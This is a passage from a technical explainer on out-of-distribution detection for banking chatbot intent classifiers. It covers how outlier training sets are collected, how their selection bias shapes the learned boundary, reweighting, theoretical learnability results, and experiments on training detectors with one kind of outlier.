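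The estimate depends on how finely the bank sorts outliers into kinds. If it merges "football scores" and "tennis scores" into "sport", fewer outliers will be the only one of their kind and the estimate will fall. Maurer avoids kinds by choosing a distance $r$ and counting the share of sample points that have no other point within $r$. This estimates the chance that the next point will be farther than $r$ from all the earlier ones. For text, the bank would still have to choose $r$, but it could measure distance between *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

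Collecting more outliers shrinks the missing mass, but sometimes very slowly. Suppose 70% of outliers belong to a few common kinds, and the other 30% are spread evenly over 3,000 rare kinds, each making up 0.01% of outliers. The expected missing mass after $n$ outliers is then close to

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

After 1,000 outliers this is still 27%. Getting it down to 3% takes about 23,000 outliers, which means labelling about 1.15 million messages if outliers make up 2% of traffic.

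We can also express the same estimate as a share of all traffic. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts Good and Turing's method to a search for "interesting" items in a larger stream, dividing the number of interesting items seen exactly once by the total number of draws. For the bank, that is 300 out of 50,000 messages, or 0.6%. If the bank gets 10,000 messages a day, about 60 will be outliers of a kind missing from its collection. The detector may well still reject most of these, if what it learned from other kinds applies to them.

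### Change

Good and Turing's estimate assumes that the next outlier comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which stops being true over time. One customer of the mattress shop in HINT3 asked "Covid19 how can you deliver", which the annotators marked as out of scope. All four commercial platforms that Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues tested took it for a question about which postcodes the shop delivers to. An outlier set from a year earlier would have contained nothing about lockdowns, however large it was, and one collected during those 15 days would probably contain too much about them for later use.

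When a detector blocks a message, some users rewrite it until it gets through. The blocking itself therefore helps make a collection of blocked messages out of date. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) singles out computer security as a field where the anomalies known today don't represent future ones.

The bank can also mislabel part of its outlier set by adding a new intent. When it adds a mortgage intent, for example, every mortgage question in the set becomes in-distribution text that is still labeled out-of-distribution.

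*A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) uses the term "unexpected" for outliers that come from a different distribution than the training examples. It describes them as inevitable wherever the training data can't fully characterize the negative class.

### How researchers build outlier sets

Lang and colleagues list three ways researchers make outlier sets: paying people to write or label outliers, holding out some classes of an existing dataset, and borrowing text from other corpora. Each method favours certain kinds of text, and most outlier sets in research don't come from random samples of live traffic.

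CLINC150 belongs to the first group. Larson and colleagues got its 1,200 out-of-scope queries from two sources. Some were mistakes by crowd workers, who meant to write queries for one of the 150 intents but wrote ones that matched none of them. The rest came from tasks that asked workers to write queries on topics the team had found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the queries from these tasks were out of scope. At that rate, workers must write about 1,450 queries to produce 1,000 usable outliers, and someone who knows all 150 intents well must check them.

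No prompt contributed more than four queries, which keeps the set varied but removes information about frequency. If customers asked about sport a hundred times as often as about medieval history, a sport prompt and a history prompt could still supply four queries each. Larson and colleagues were aiming for a varied set rather than a representative one. The mistakes are probably biased in the opposite direction from the Wikipedia topics, towards text that narrowly misses a supported intent, because the workers were trying to write queries that matched one.

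*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) describes stricter rules for a dataset called ROSTD, which adds 4,590 outliers to an existing set of requests about alarms, reminders and the weather. The people writing the outliers saw five examples of each known intent, could scroll through more, and had to write something that matched none of those intents. Two people who had not written any of the sentences then judged whether each one was OOD or ID. Sentences were kept if both judged them OOD and removed if both judged them ID. A third annotator settled disagreements, so borderline sentences could survive.

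Gangal and colleagues sorted the results into six overlapping kinds:

- requests for actions beyond the system's powers, such as "fix a pot of coffee"
- questions about the user's own past actions, such as "how much did I spend yesterday"
- plain statements
- underspecified queries (34% of the set)
- speculative questions
- subjective questions, such as what colour goes with navy blue (28%)

These percentages describe what English speakers think of when they look at a list of intents and try to avoid it. Writers also had to produce grammatical, sensible English, so that the outliers would not be too easy to spot, and the researchers deleted anything shorter than three words. These rules excluded "hello", "???" and much of what people type into a chat window. Gangal and colleagues recognize the general problem and list slang, rhetorical questions and mixed languages among the things that would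 be hard to cover with a limited set of OOD examples.

Fixing the categories in advance gives researchers more control over the mix, but they still have to choose the proportions. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) tests how language models handle operators who depart from a diagnostic procedure for factory equipment. Of its 1,654 off-procedure inputs, 50.5% concern gaps in the procedure's coverage, 29.7% concern undocumented malfunctions, and 19.8% are unrelated questions. A factory whose operators mostly ask unrelated questions would need a different mix.

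Holding out classes takes much less work. A researcher removes some categories of a labelled dataset from training and treats their texts as outliers. The choice of categories is fairly arbitrary. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) holds out the Python questions from a Stack Overflow dataset and the reminder intents from the ID part of ROSTD. It also holds out six of the mattress shop's 21 intents, including warranties and delivery delays. There are 54,264 possible sets of six. Gangal and colleagues averaged over five random splits of another dataset, which makes the result depend less on one choice.

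Averaging over splits doesn't remove a bias they all share. Every held-out class is something a designer once thought worth supporting, with a clear definition and plenty of examples. One-off questions never become classes, so the held-out data always lacks the long tail. Larson and colleagues made a related complaint, that such outliers come from "a small set of coherent classes". The bank also can't easily use this method, because it wants its assistant to support every intent on its list. To hold any out, it would have to train several classifiers that each leave out different intents.

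Borrowing out-of-distribution text from other corpora takes little effort. Lee and Shalyminov needed outliers for test dialogues about booking restaurants and cinema tickets, so they took 1,198 utterances from a travel-booking dataset, 3,030 from one covering calendars, weather and navigation, and 968 from one about bus times. They used only each user's first utterance, to avoid incomplete phrases. The outliers are therefore all opening requests to an assistant, in domains that already had a dialogue dataset. They differ from the test dialogues in source as well as topic.

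In one experiment, Larson and colleagues added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to 250 out-of-scope training queries. Over 98% of the out-of-scope training examples therefore came from Wikipedia, but people rarely type encyclopedia prose to a banking assistant.

### Are the logs of a deployed system a fair sample?

Instead of inventing outliers, the bank can use the ones its customers send. If it draws messages at random from its logs and labels every one, the outliers among them are a representative sample of the OOD messages it received in the period the logs cover.

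But the bank has no logs when it first needs them, because the assistant has to decline questions about sport from its first day. Old chats with human staff might help, but people may well ask a person things they wouldn't ask a machine, and vice versa. The first weeks of logs are also biased if early users are unusually curious or are testing what the assistant can do.

Rare kinds of outlier are also a problem, because a representative sample can still lack most kinds. In the example with 3,000 rare kinds, a perfectly random sample of 1,000 outliers would miss about 2,700 of them. Each missing kind makes up only 0.01% of outliers, so the sample would still have the right proportions, but together the missing kinds account for more than a quarter of future outliers.

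How a system keeps its logs can introduce a further bias. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch voice assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. They collected six months of *fallbacks*, which are inputs for which the intent classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. Fallbacks made up 6–7% of all requests. After removing duplicates, replies within a dialogue and empty transcripts, the team had 3,030 utterances, and labelled them by hand:

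| What the utterance was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the assistant | 2,138 | 70.6% |
| A clear request that the assistant supports | 731 | 24.1% |
| A clear request that it does not support | 103 | 3.4% |
| An unclear or multiple request | 58 | 1.9% |

Neither CLINC150 nor ROSTD could contain the largest group, which includes background conversation and sound from radios and televisions, because nobody writes such text on purpose. Real logs include things that paid writers don't think of.

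But this log contains only what the classifier was unsure about. If a user asked for something unsupported and the classifier confidently mistook it for a supported request, the utterance never became a fallback. The log suited Schneider and colleagues, who wanted to know how to recover from fallbacks, but a developer who trained a detector on it would have no examples of the outliers that had fooled the classifier, which are the ones the detector most needs to catch. Removing duplicates also changes the proportions. When the team ran a classifier over all 7,857 original records, they found a moderately different mix, with more unintended speech.

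Random logging avoids this bias, but the bank has to label every message it samples. It also has to repeat the work because customers and products keep changing. If 2% of its traffic is OOD and it wants 1,000 new outliers every quarter, it has to label about 200,000 messages a year.

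## How do the chosen outliers determine the boundary a classifier learns?

Suppose the bank skips the labelling and uses sentences from Wikipedia as its outliers, while a second bank with the same intents uses out-of-scope messages from its own logs. Both train the same network on the same banking messages. The two detectors will classify some texts differently, and a short calculation shows which ones.

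### The ratio behind the score

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a binary classifier would output if it had unlimited data and training found the best possible solution. Let $p(x|i)$ be the probability of text $x$ under the ID source and $p(x|o)$ its probability under the source of the training outliers. Let $p(i)$ and $p(o)$ be the shares of ID text and outliers in the training set. If the classifier gives $x$ a probability $q$ of being ID, then $x$ contributes this much to the expected loss:

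$$-\,p(x|i)\,p(i)\log q \;-\; p(x|o)\,p(o)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives the best value:

$$q = p(i|x) = \frac{a}{a + b}, \qquad \text{where } a = p(i)\,p(x|i) \text{ and } b = p(o)\,p(x|o)$$

Dividing top and bottom by $p(x|o)\,p(i)$ makes the structure clearer:

$$p(i|x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + \lambda}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|o)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p(o)}{p(i)}$$

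This expression rises with $r(x)$ for any positive $\lambda$, so the detector's OOD score, $1 - p(i|x)$, ranks texts by how much more common they are in the ID source than among the training outliers. If customers later send outliers from the same distribution as the training outliers, no detector can do better. But $p(x|o)$ describes the outliers the developers collected, so collecting different ones changes the ranking, even if the ID data stay the same.

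The share of outliers in the training set affects the threshold but not the ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects a text when $r(x) < \lambda$. The larger of CLINC150's two outlier training sets has 250 outliers and 15,000 ID queries, so $\lambda$ is 1/60. An ideal binary detector trained on these data would reject a text only if it was more than 60 times as probable among the outliers as among the ID queries. This may partly explain why real detectors trained on these data reject too few out-of-scope queries.

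### An invented example

In this example, all the numbers are invented. The detector sees only two features of a text: whether it contains money words, such as "account" or "savings", and whether it has the form of a request. "What's my savings balance" has both features, "how long do I boil an egg" is a request without money words, "The bank opened in 1864" has money words only, and "The river flows north" has neither. The four kinds of text make up these shares of each source:

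| Kind of text | ID text | Wikipedia outliers | User outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money words and request | 72% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Request only | 18% | 0.9% | 80% |
| Money words only | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Neither | 2% | 90% | 8% |

With equal numbers of ID texts and outliers in training, $p(i)$ and $p(o)$ cancel. The ideal detector divides the ID share by the sum of the ID share and the outlier share, and accepts the text if the result is above 50%:

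| Kind of text | $p(i|x)$, trained on Wikipedia | $p(i|x)$, trained on user outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Money words and request | 72 / 72.1 = 99.9%, accept | 72 / 82 = 87.8%, accept |
| Request only | 18 / 18.9 = 95.2%, accept | 18 / 98 = 18.4%, reject |
| Money words only | 8 / 17 = 47.1%, reject | 8 / 10 = 80.0%, accept |
| Neither | 2 / 92 = 2.2%, reject | 2 / 10 = 20.0%, reject |

Adding up the shares of the rejected kinds gives the performance of each detector:

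| Training outliers | Wikipedia outliers caught | User outliers caught | ID text rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9 + 90 = 99% | 2 + 8 = 10% | 8 + 2 = 10% |
| User messages | 0.9 + 90 = 90.9% | 80 + 8 = 88% | 18 + 2 = 20% |

The detector trained on Wikipedia in effect checks only whether a text is a request, because encyclopedia sentences almost never are. That is enough to reject Wikipedia text, but most customers who ask about eggs or football also phrase their messages as requests, so the detector accepts 90% of the user outliers. The detector trained on user outliers checks for money words instead. It rejects twice as much ID text as the Wikipedia detector, because user outliers look more like banking messages and are harder to separate from them.

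Training on user outliers does less damage than training on Wikipedia sentences, because the resulting detector catches Wikipedia sentences slightly more often than the outliers it trained on. The two collections lead to different probabilities for all four kinds of text, but different decisions on only two. A skewed sample always changes the scores, but it causes extra errors only where it moves a score across the threshold or changes the ranking of texts that matter.

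Some of the Wikipedia detector's errors come from its threshold. Its AUROC on user outliers is 78%, against 84% for the detector trained on them. That gap is much smaller than the gap in how many user outliers they catch at the 50% threshold, which is 10% against 88%. If the bank raised the threshold to 96%, the Wikipedia detector would also reject texts that are only requests. It would then catch 90% of user outliers, but it would also reject 28% of ID text. However, a bank with only Wikipedia outliers has no reason to move the threshold, because 50% seems to work very well.

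The proportions of an outlier set matter as well as its contents, so adding a few user messages to a large Wikipedia set may change nothing. In the invented example, the mixture that Larson and colleagues tried, with over 98% Wikipedia sentences, leads to the same four decisions as Wikipedia alone. If the total weight of the outliers is held fixed, user messages have to make up about 22% of them before the detector starts rejecting texts that are only requests.

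### Selection bias in the ratio

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give a general mathematical account of selection bias. Applied to outliers, it goes as follows. Let $p_{\text{true}}(x)$ be the distribution of OOD texts that customers will send, and let $\sigma(x)$ be the chance that the developers' way of collecting outliers picks up a text $x$ when it occurs. If $\bar\sigma$ is the average of this chance over all OOD texts, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the collected outliers:

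$$p(x|o) = p_{\text{true}}(x)\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\bar\sigma}$$

The collected distribution is the true one multiplied by the chance of selection, and the constant $\bar\sigma$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the chance is the same for every text, the collection is unbiased, whatever its size. Otherwise the bias passes straight into the ratio that the detector estimates:

$$\frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|o)} = \frac{p(x|i)}{p_{\text{true}}(x)} \cdot \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma(x)}$$

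Suppose messages that mention a mortgage make up 2% of ID text, because some customers move money to pay theirs, and 6% of true OOD text. If the detector can't distinguish the ID mortgage messages from the OOD ones, it should give them all a 25% probability of being ID and reject them. But if the developers were only a tenth as likely to collect OOD mortgage messages as the average outlier, these messages make up only 0.6% of the collected outliers. The detector then gives mortgage messages a 77% probability (2/2.6) of being ID and accepts them.

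Reweighting can undo this. Cortes and colleagues multiply the loss on each training example by $\bar\sigma/\sigma(x)$, so each mortgage outlier would count ten times. They prove that if the weights are exact and every text in the true distribution has some chance of selection, the expected weighted loss on the biased sample equals the expected loss on the true distribution.

The same correction works for Wikipedia sentences, with the ratio $p_{\text{true}}(x)/p(x|o)$ as the weight, even though they are not a biased selection from customers' messages, since customers rarely send them. In the invented example, each Wikipedia sentence that is only a request would get a weight of 80/0.9, or about 89, and each sentence with neither feature would get a weight of 8/90, or about 0.09. The Wikipedia detector would then make the same decisions as the one trained on user outliers.

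However, a few sentences would have nearly all the weight. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each example. For 1,000 Wikipedia outliers with these weights, it is about 12. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that, in general, reweighting reduces bias but increases the variance of what the model learns. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that with strong selection bias the resulting errors can be very large.

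The developers also need to know the weights. Cortes and colleagues estimate the chance of selection by comparing the biased sample with a large unlabelled sample from the true distribution. A bank's unlabelled traffic mixes OOD messages with ID ones, so the bank would first have to find the OOD messages, which is the detector's job. It could instead label a small random sample of traffic to estimate how common the main kinds of outlier are, then use those estimates to reweight a large, skewed collection. Cortes and colleagues prove that small errors in the weights can change the test error only slightly for some stable learning algorithms, such as support vector machines, but they don't prove this for neural networks.

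In one experiment with language models, reweighting corrected only part of the bias from selecting a sample. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how faithfully a model's answers follow its written reasoning. The score was 50.7% over all problems but about 58% over the problems the model answered correctly, which are a biased sample. Reweighting by the estimated chance of a correct answer, given the number of steps in the problem, lowered the second score only to 56.4%, or to 55.5% with a more flexible estimate. These reductions closed 23% and 34% of the gap, presumably because the model's success depended on more than the number of steps.

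Reweighting can't help with a kind of text that has no chance of being selected, because there are no examples of it to weight. If Wikipedia contained no requests without money words in the invented example, the ideal detector would give every such text a 100% probability of being ID and accept the 80% of user outliers that are of this kind. *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011) discusses the same limit in astronomy, where the training data often lack whole kinds of star that later surveys record. It recommends choosing new examples to label instead of reweighting the old ones. For the bank, that would mean labelling messages from live traffic, which could include questions about lockdowns that outliers collected before Covid lack.

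### Text that neither source contains

The formula for $p(i|x)$ is undefined (0/0) when $x$ has zero probability in both sources. Both terms of the loss are zero for such a text, so the classifier can output anything there without affecting its training loss.

In a simpler version of the example, suppose every ID text is a request with money words and every training outlier has neither feature, so no training text has only one of them. A detector could check for money words, for the form of a request, for both, or for at least one. All four rules classify the training data perfectly, but they disagree about the egg question. The outliers don't rule out any of the four, so which one a network learns depends on its architecture, its pretraining and the details of the training procedure.

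A detector can learn to separate its training data by an irrelevant technical difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it is vital to avoid such differences between the in-distribution images and the training outliers. If developers resize the two sets with different methods, for example, a detector can learn to recognise the method, so it separates its training data perfectly but fails to generalise to other outliers. The same could happen with text. If a bank's customers never end a message with a full stop, and every Wikipedia sentence used as an outlier does, a detector could reach perfect accuracy on that data by checking only the last character.

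Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing a source of outliers that gives every possible input some probability, so that the ratio is defined everywhere. For text, the developers could meet this condition in theory by replacing 1% of their outliers with random strings of words, which would give every string up to some maximum length a positive probability. But the probability of drawing a question about eggs this way is so small that one would never appear in a real training set.

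### An extra class and a confidence penalty

The same analysis covers the other two ways of training on outliers. With an extra class, the ideal classifier gives the label $K+1$ a probability of $1 - p(i|x)$. It divides the remaining $p(i|x)$ among the known categories, in the proportions that an ordinary classifier would use. A developer who takes the extra class's probability as the OOD score therefore gets the same score as from the binary classifier:

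$$s_1(x) = 1 - p(i|x)$$

Alternatively, the developer can look at the highest probability among the $K$ known categories. Let $m(x)$ be the highest probability that an ideal ordinary classifier would give $x$ if $x$ were known to be ID. The score is then

$$s_2(x) = 1 - p(i|x)\,m(x)$$

The confidence penalty of outlier exposure leads to a third score. The loss has two targets: the correct category for ID text, and $1/K$ for every category for outliers. When a text could have come from either source, the loss is smallest at the weighted average of these two targets. If the weight of the penalty matches the ratio of outliers to ID text, the ideal output for category $y$ is

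$$p(y|x) = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + \frac{1 - p(i|x)}{K}$$

and 1 minus the top probability comes to

$$s_3(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{K} - p(i|x)\left(m(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

$s_2$ and $s_3$ combine the density ratio with the ordinary classifier's certainty. Suppose a customer types "savings", which could be a balance request or a transfer. The message has a 90% probability of being ID, but the classifier splits its probability evenly between the two intents, so $m(x)$ is 0.5. Another customer asks to transfer a loan to a different lender. This message has a 60% probability of being ID, and the classifier assigns a 95% probability to the transfer intent, assuming the message is ID. The extra-class score $s_1$ is 0.10 for the savings message and 0.40 for the loan message, so it ranks the loan message as more likely to be OOD. With 150 intents, $s_3$ is 0.55 for the savings message and 0.43 for the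 loan message, which reverses the order.

If the training outliers match the ones that customers will send, this mixing introduces an error, because $s_1$ is already optimal. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a classifier names the issuing country of one-euro coins from photos and the training outliers are pictures of poker chips. One side of the coin is identical in every country, so the best prediction for a photo of that side is $1/K$ for each country. The confidence penalty trains the classifier to make the same prediction for a poker chip, so $s_3$ can't separate the two, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ can. A bank would have a similar problem with "hi, can you help me with something" if that message appeared equally often under every intent.

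When the training outliers are unlike the later ones, though, the classifier's certainty helps because it comes from the ID labels and doesn't depend on the ratio alone. In one experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on photos of ten kinds of object, with photos of house numbers as the only outliers. The binary detector's average AUROC on other outliers was 58.5%. Combining its output with the classifier's certainty, as in $s_2$, raised that to 90.2%. They recommend $s_2$ as the safest option when developers don't know which outliers to expect.

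### Density estimation against random strings

Flagging text that has a low probability under the ID distribution implicitly treats the outliers as uniform noise, meaning that every possible input is equally probable. In that case $p(x|o)$ is a constant, so ranking by $p(x|i)/p(x|o)$ is the same as ranking by $p(x|i)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that an ideal density estimator ranks inputs exactly as an ideal detector trained against uniform noise would.

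Uniform noise consists of random pixels for images and, for text, strings of words drawn at random from the vocabulary, up to some maximum length. Most of these strings are long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a limit of 20 words, there are 10,000 times as many 20-word strings as 19-word ones, so about 99.99% of the noise has the maximum length. A detector that uses the raw probability of a text therefore tends to treat short texts as ID and long ones as OOD. Developers can reduce this effect by assuming noise in which every length is equally common, which means multiplying the probability of an $n$-word text by $10{,}000^n$.

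Banking messages are easy to tell from strings of random words, so a network can learn to separate them without learning how banking differs from cookery. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with images. A binary detector trained against random pixels had an AUROC of 100% on random pixels but averaged 45.9% on seven other sets of outliers, slightly worse than chance. A generative model that estimated the density directly also scored 100% on random pixels and averaged 58.0% on the other sets. The two methods are equivalent in theory, but they failed on different sets. The binary detector scored 71.2% on house numbers and 34.7% on pictures of classrooms, while the generative model scored 21.0% and 83.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute these differences to random fluctuation, because neither kind of training constrains the model on real images of other things.

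Density estimation works better than this for some kinds of text. Arora and colleagues' language model separated business reviews from short film reviews almost perfectly, though the same method did poorly on unfamiliar news topics. It may have done well on the reviews because a language model learns to predict each next word of a real sentence. Training therefore compares the right word with thousands of alternatives in a sensible context, which is much harder than recognising random strings.

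### Can any method be sure to work?

Leaving outliers out of training doesn't remove the problem of unknown OOD text. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector trained only on ID data can be guaranteed to succeed. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own ID and OOD distributions. They call OOD detection *learnable* in that set if a single algorithm's error converges to the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of ID examples grows, at a rate that holds across all the situations.

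They proved that detection is not learnable if the set includes every possible situation. This holds for any class of models that contains at least two different ways of dividing inputs into ID and OOD. The invented example shows why. Suppose one bank's customers send the Wikipedia outliers and another bank's customers send the user outliers. The ID text is the same at both banks, so no amount of it contains information about which outliers will arrive. The best rule for the Wikipedia bank misclassifies 5.5% of an even mix of ID text and outliers there, but 50% at the other bank. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), has similar results for AUROC. The example agrees with them, because the best ranking puts "request only" above "money words only" at the Wikipedia bank and below it at the other.

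This argument depends on overlap, meaning that some inputs can be either ID or OOD. Fang and colleagues found that OOD detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Their second impossibility theorem concerns the *VC dimension* of a class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension, which guarantees learnability in ordinary classification. It does not guarantee learnability in OOD detection if the models can accept infinitely many inputs as ID and each input is rejected by at least one model in the class.

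Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result. They showed that detection is still not learnable without further assumptions, even with no limit on the class of models and with the number of examples needed allowed to vary from one situation to another. One of their constructions uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of accepted numbers doesn't reveal which number is the exception. They also showed that if a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every situation where in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap. If 2% of inputs are OOD, that bound is 1.96%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 2%.

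These are worst-case results. Both papers also give conditions that make detection learnable, some of which fit text better than others.

Fang and colleagues proved that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, a large enough standard neural network can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition. But the guarantee is of little practical use, because a detector could meet it by memorising its training messages and rejecting everything else. If customers used the 100 million versions of a single transfer template equally often, such a detector would need about 300 million training examples to recognise 95% of new messages.

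If every outlier lies farther than some known distance $\tau$ from all ID text, a detector can safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this works given enough examples. The assumption is reasonable when someone asks a bank about astronauts, as long as the model's embeddings keep that question far from the ID text. It is much less plausible for near OOD text, because many unsupported requests differ from supported ones by only a few words, as "what's my balance at my other bank" differs from "what's my balance". Fang and colleagues call near OOD detection an open question and note that ID and OOD text may overlap in this setting.

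Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection can be learnable without a gap between ID and OOD inputs, if the two don't overlap and the density of either one changes gradually. Strings of words have no density in this sense, so the condition could apply only to their embeddings, and only approximately. Adding a word such as "not" can change what a customer is asking for but may barely change the embedding.

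Fang and colleagues' *compatibility* condition requires a single rule that is close to optimal for the ID text and every OOD distribution that might occur with it. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. The invented example violates it because two features are too few to separate banking requests from others. With a richer description of each text, the rule "accept whatever matches an intent on the list" might satisfy it, at least for requests whose meaning is clear from the words. But "Can you change it for me?" could be a supported request from one customer and an unsupported one from another, in which case no rule based on the message alone works for both.

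This last condition seems the most plausible for a bank with a clear list of intents, but it requires a lot of information in advance. The algorithm must start with the set of possible ID distributions and a suitable rule for each, and it uses the ID examples only to identify which distribution applies. In practice, some of that information might come from pretraining or from descriptions of the intents.

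Fang and colleagues leave out detectors trained on outliers because they consider access to OOD data a strong assumption, though they note that such detectors perform much better. Their basic argument still applies to a fixed collection of outliers. A bank that trains on Wikipedia sentences has the same training data whether its customers will ask about eggs or mortgages, so it can't be sure of learning the best detector for both. Training only on ID data, as Zhou and colleagues propose, doesn't guarantee that either. Both approaches rely on an assumption about how OOD text differs from ID text, and only experiments can show which assumption works better.

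## What happens when a detector trained on a few kinds of outliers meets new kinds?

If a bank trains its detector on mortgage questions as examples of outliers, the detector should get better at spotting mortgage questions. But customers will also ask about eggs and football, and recall on those questions could go up or down. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) tests this most directly, though on images and radio signals rather than text. It trains detectors on one kind of outlier and measures their recall on each of the other kinds separately.

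### One kind in training, the rest in testing

Ye and colleagues compared each detector with a similar one trained only on ID data. They set both thresholds to reject 5% of ID data, because a detector can always raise its recall by rejecting more of everything. The *relative scoring bias* is the difference in recall that remains:

$$\xi(s, s') = \text{recall}(s') - \text{recall}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the score of the detector trained without outliers and $s'$ is the score of the one trained with them. If the first detector catches 92% of one kind of outlier and the second catches 29%, the relative scoring bias for that kind is −63 percentage points.

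The three datasets contain small pictures of clothing, satellite images of soil, and measurements of a mobile network's radio spectrum, some of which include attacks. In each, Ye and colleagues chose one class as ID data and another as training outliers, with one outlier for every ten ID examples. The remaining classes appeared only in testing.

They tested six detectors, two trained on ID data alone and four that also used the outliers. One of the ID-only detectors, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place ID examples close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the OOD score. Deep SAD works the same way but also pushes the training outliers away from the point.

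The table gives the recall of these two detectors when the ID data are pictures of tops. The first column of figures is for Deep SVDD and the other three are for Deep SAD.

| Test outliers | No training outliers | Trained on shirts | Trained on sneakers | Trained on both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
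| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look like tops, so they are near OOD. Training on them made the detector much better at catching pullovers and coats, which were missing from its training data, and much worse at catching boots, sneakers and trousers. Average recall over the eight kinds missing from training rose only from 38% to 40%, so the average alone would not reveal that recall on boots fell by 63 points.

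Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved recall on sandals, boots and bags but barely changed it on the other unseen kinds. Average recall on all eight unseen kinds rose from 32% to 45%.

The radio signals show the same contrast. Training on a narrowband attack, which resembles normal traffic, raised recall on that attack and a second narrowband one from almost zero to at least 93%. But recall on two wideband attacks, which Deep SVDD had caught 99% of the time, fell to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband attack instead kept recall on both wideband attacks near 100%, but the detector still missed at least 94% of the narrowband ones. So training on outliers far from the ID data did no harm here, but it didn't help detect the difficult kinds.

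The pattern has exceptions. A third detector, trained on sneakers, caught only 11% of trousers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD, so dissimilar training outliers aren't always harmless. In the satellite images, training on a soil close to the ID soil raised recall on red soil from 67% to 92% but lowered it on soil with plant stubble from 40% to 19%. In pixel distance, the stubble was only slightly further from the training outliers than the red soil was. Similarity to the training outliers therefore only roughly predicts whether recall will rise or fall.

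Training the detector on both shirts and sneakers removed most of the harm. Average recall on the seven kinds still missing from training rose from 35% to 66%, but recall on trousers, which are fairly unlike both, fell to 5%. A developer who had never thought of trousers would not have noticed the drop.

Ye and colleagues also worked out how many test examples it takes to measure the relative scoring bias. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples are outliers, the number needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ under some smoothness conditions, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The result assumes that the test outliers are a random sample of those the detector will meet, and the bank can't get such a sample before launch.

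### Why near outliers can do more damage

Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *From Unsupervised to Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets*, used Deep SVDD and Deep SAD to recognise ships by radar. If $d(x)$ is the distance of an example from the centre, Deep SAD minimises this loss, apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large:

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i)^2 + \eta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{d(\tilde{x}_j)^2}\right]$$

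The first sum covers the $n$ ID examples and falls as they move towards the centre. The second, weighted by $\eta$, covers the $m$ training outliers and falls as they move away from the centre. An outlier at distance 1 adds 1 to the second sum, while one at distance 10 adds only 0.01, so outliers that are already far away have little effect on training.

Near outliers start close to the centre, so the network has to change a lot to separate them from the ID data. Ye and colleagues attribute the uneven results to these large changes in the score. When the network learns to separate shirts from tops, the loss has no term for boots, so the changes can move boots closer to the centre. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in detectors with other losses.

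The radar experiment had four classes: cargo ships, fishing boats, passenger ships and tankers. Bauw and colleagues took each in turn as ID data and used one of the others at a time as training outliers. Labelled outliers raised the average AUROC when the ID data was cargo ships or passenger ships. The average included the outlier class used in training, so some of the gain may have come from that class.

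With tankers as ID data, the average fell, and Bauw and colleagues traced the drop to the runs with cargo ships as outliers. The two types are similar in size, but swapping their roles caused no such drop, so closeness to the ID data can't explain it alone. When outliers did help, making them 1% of the training data helped about as much as making them 10%. More examples of the same kind apparently add little once the detector has learned that part of the boundary.

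### A detector that learned "blue"

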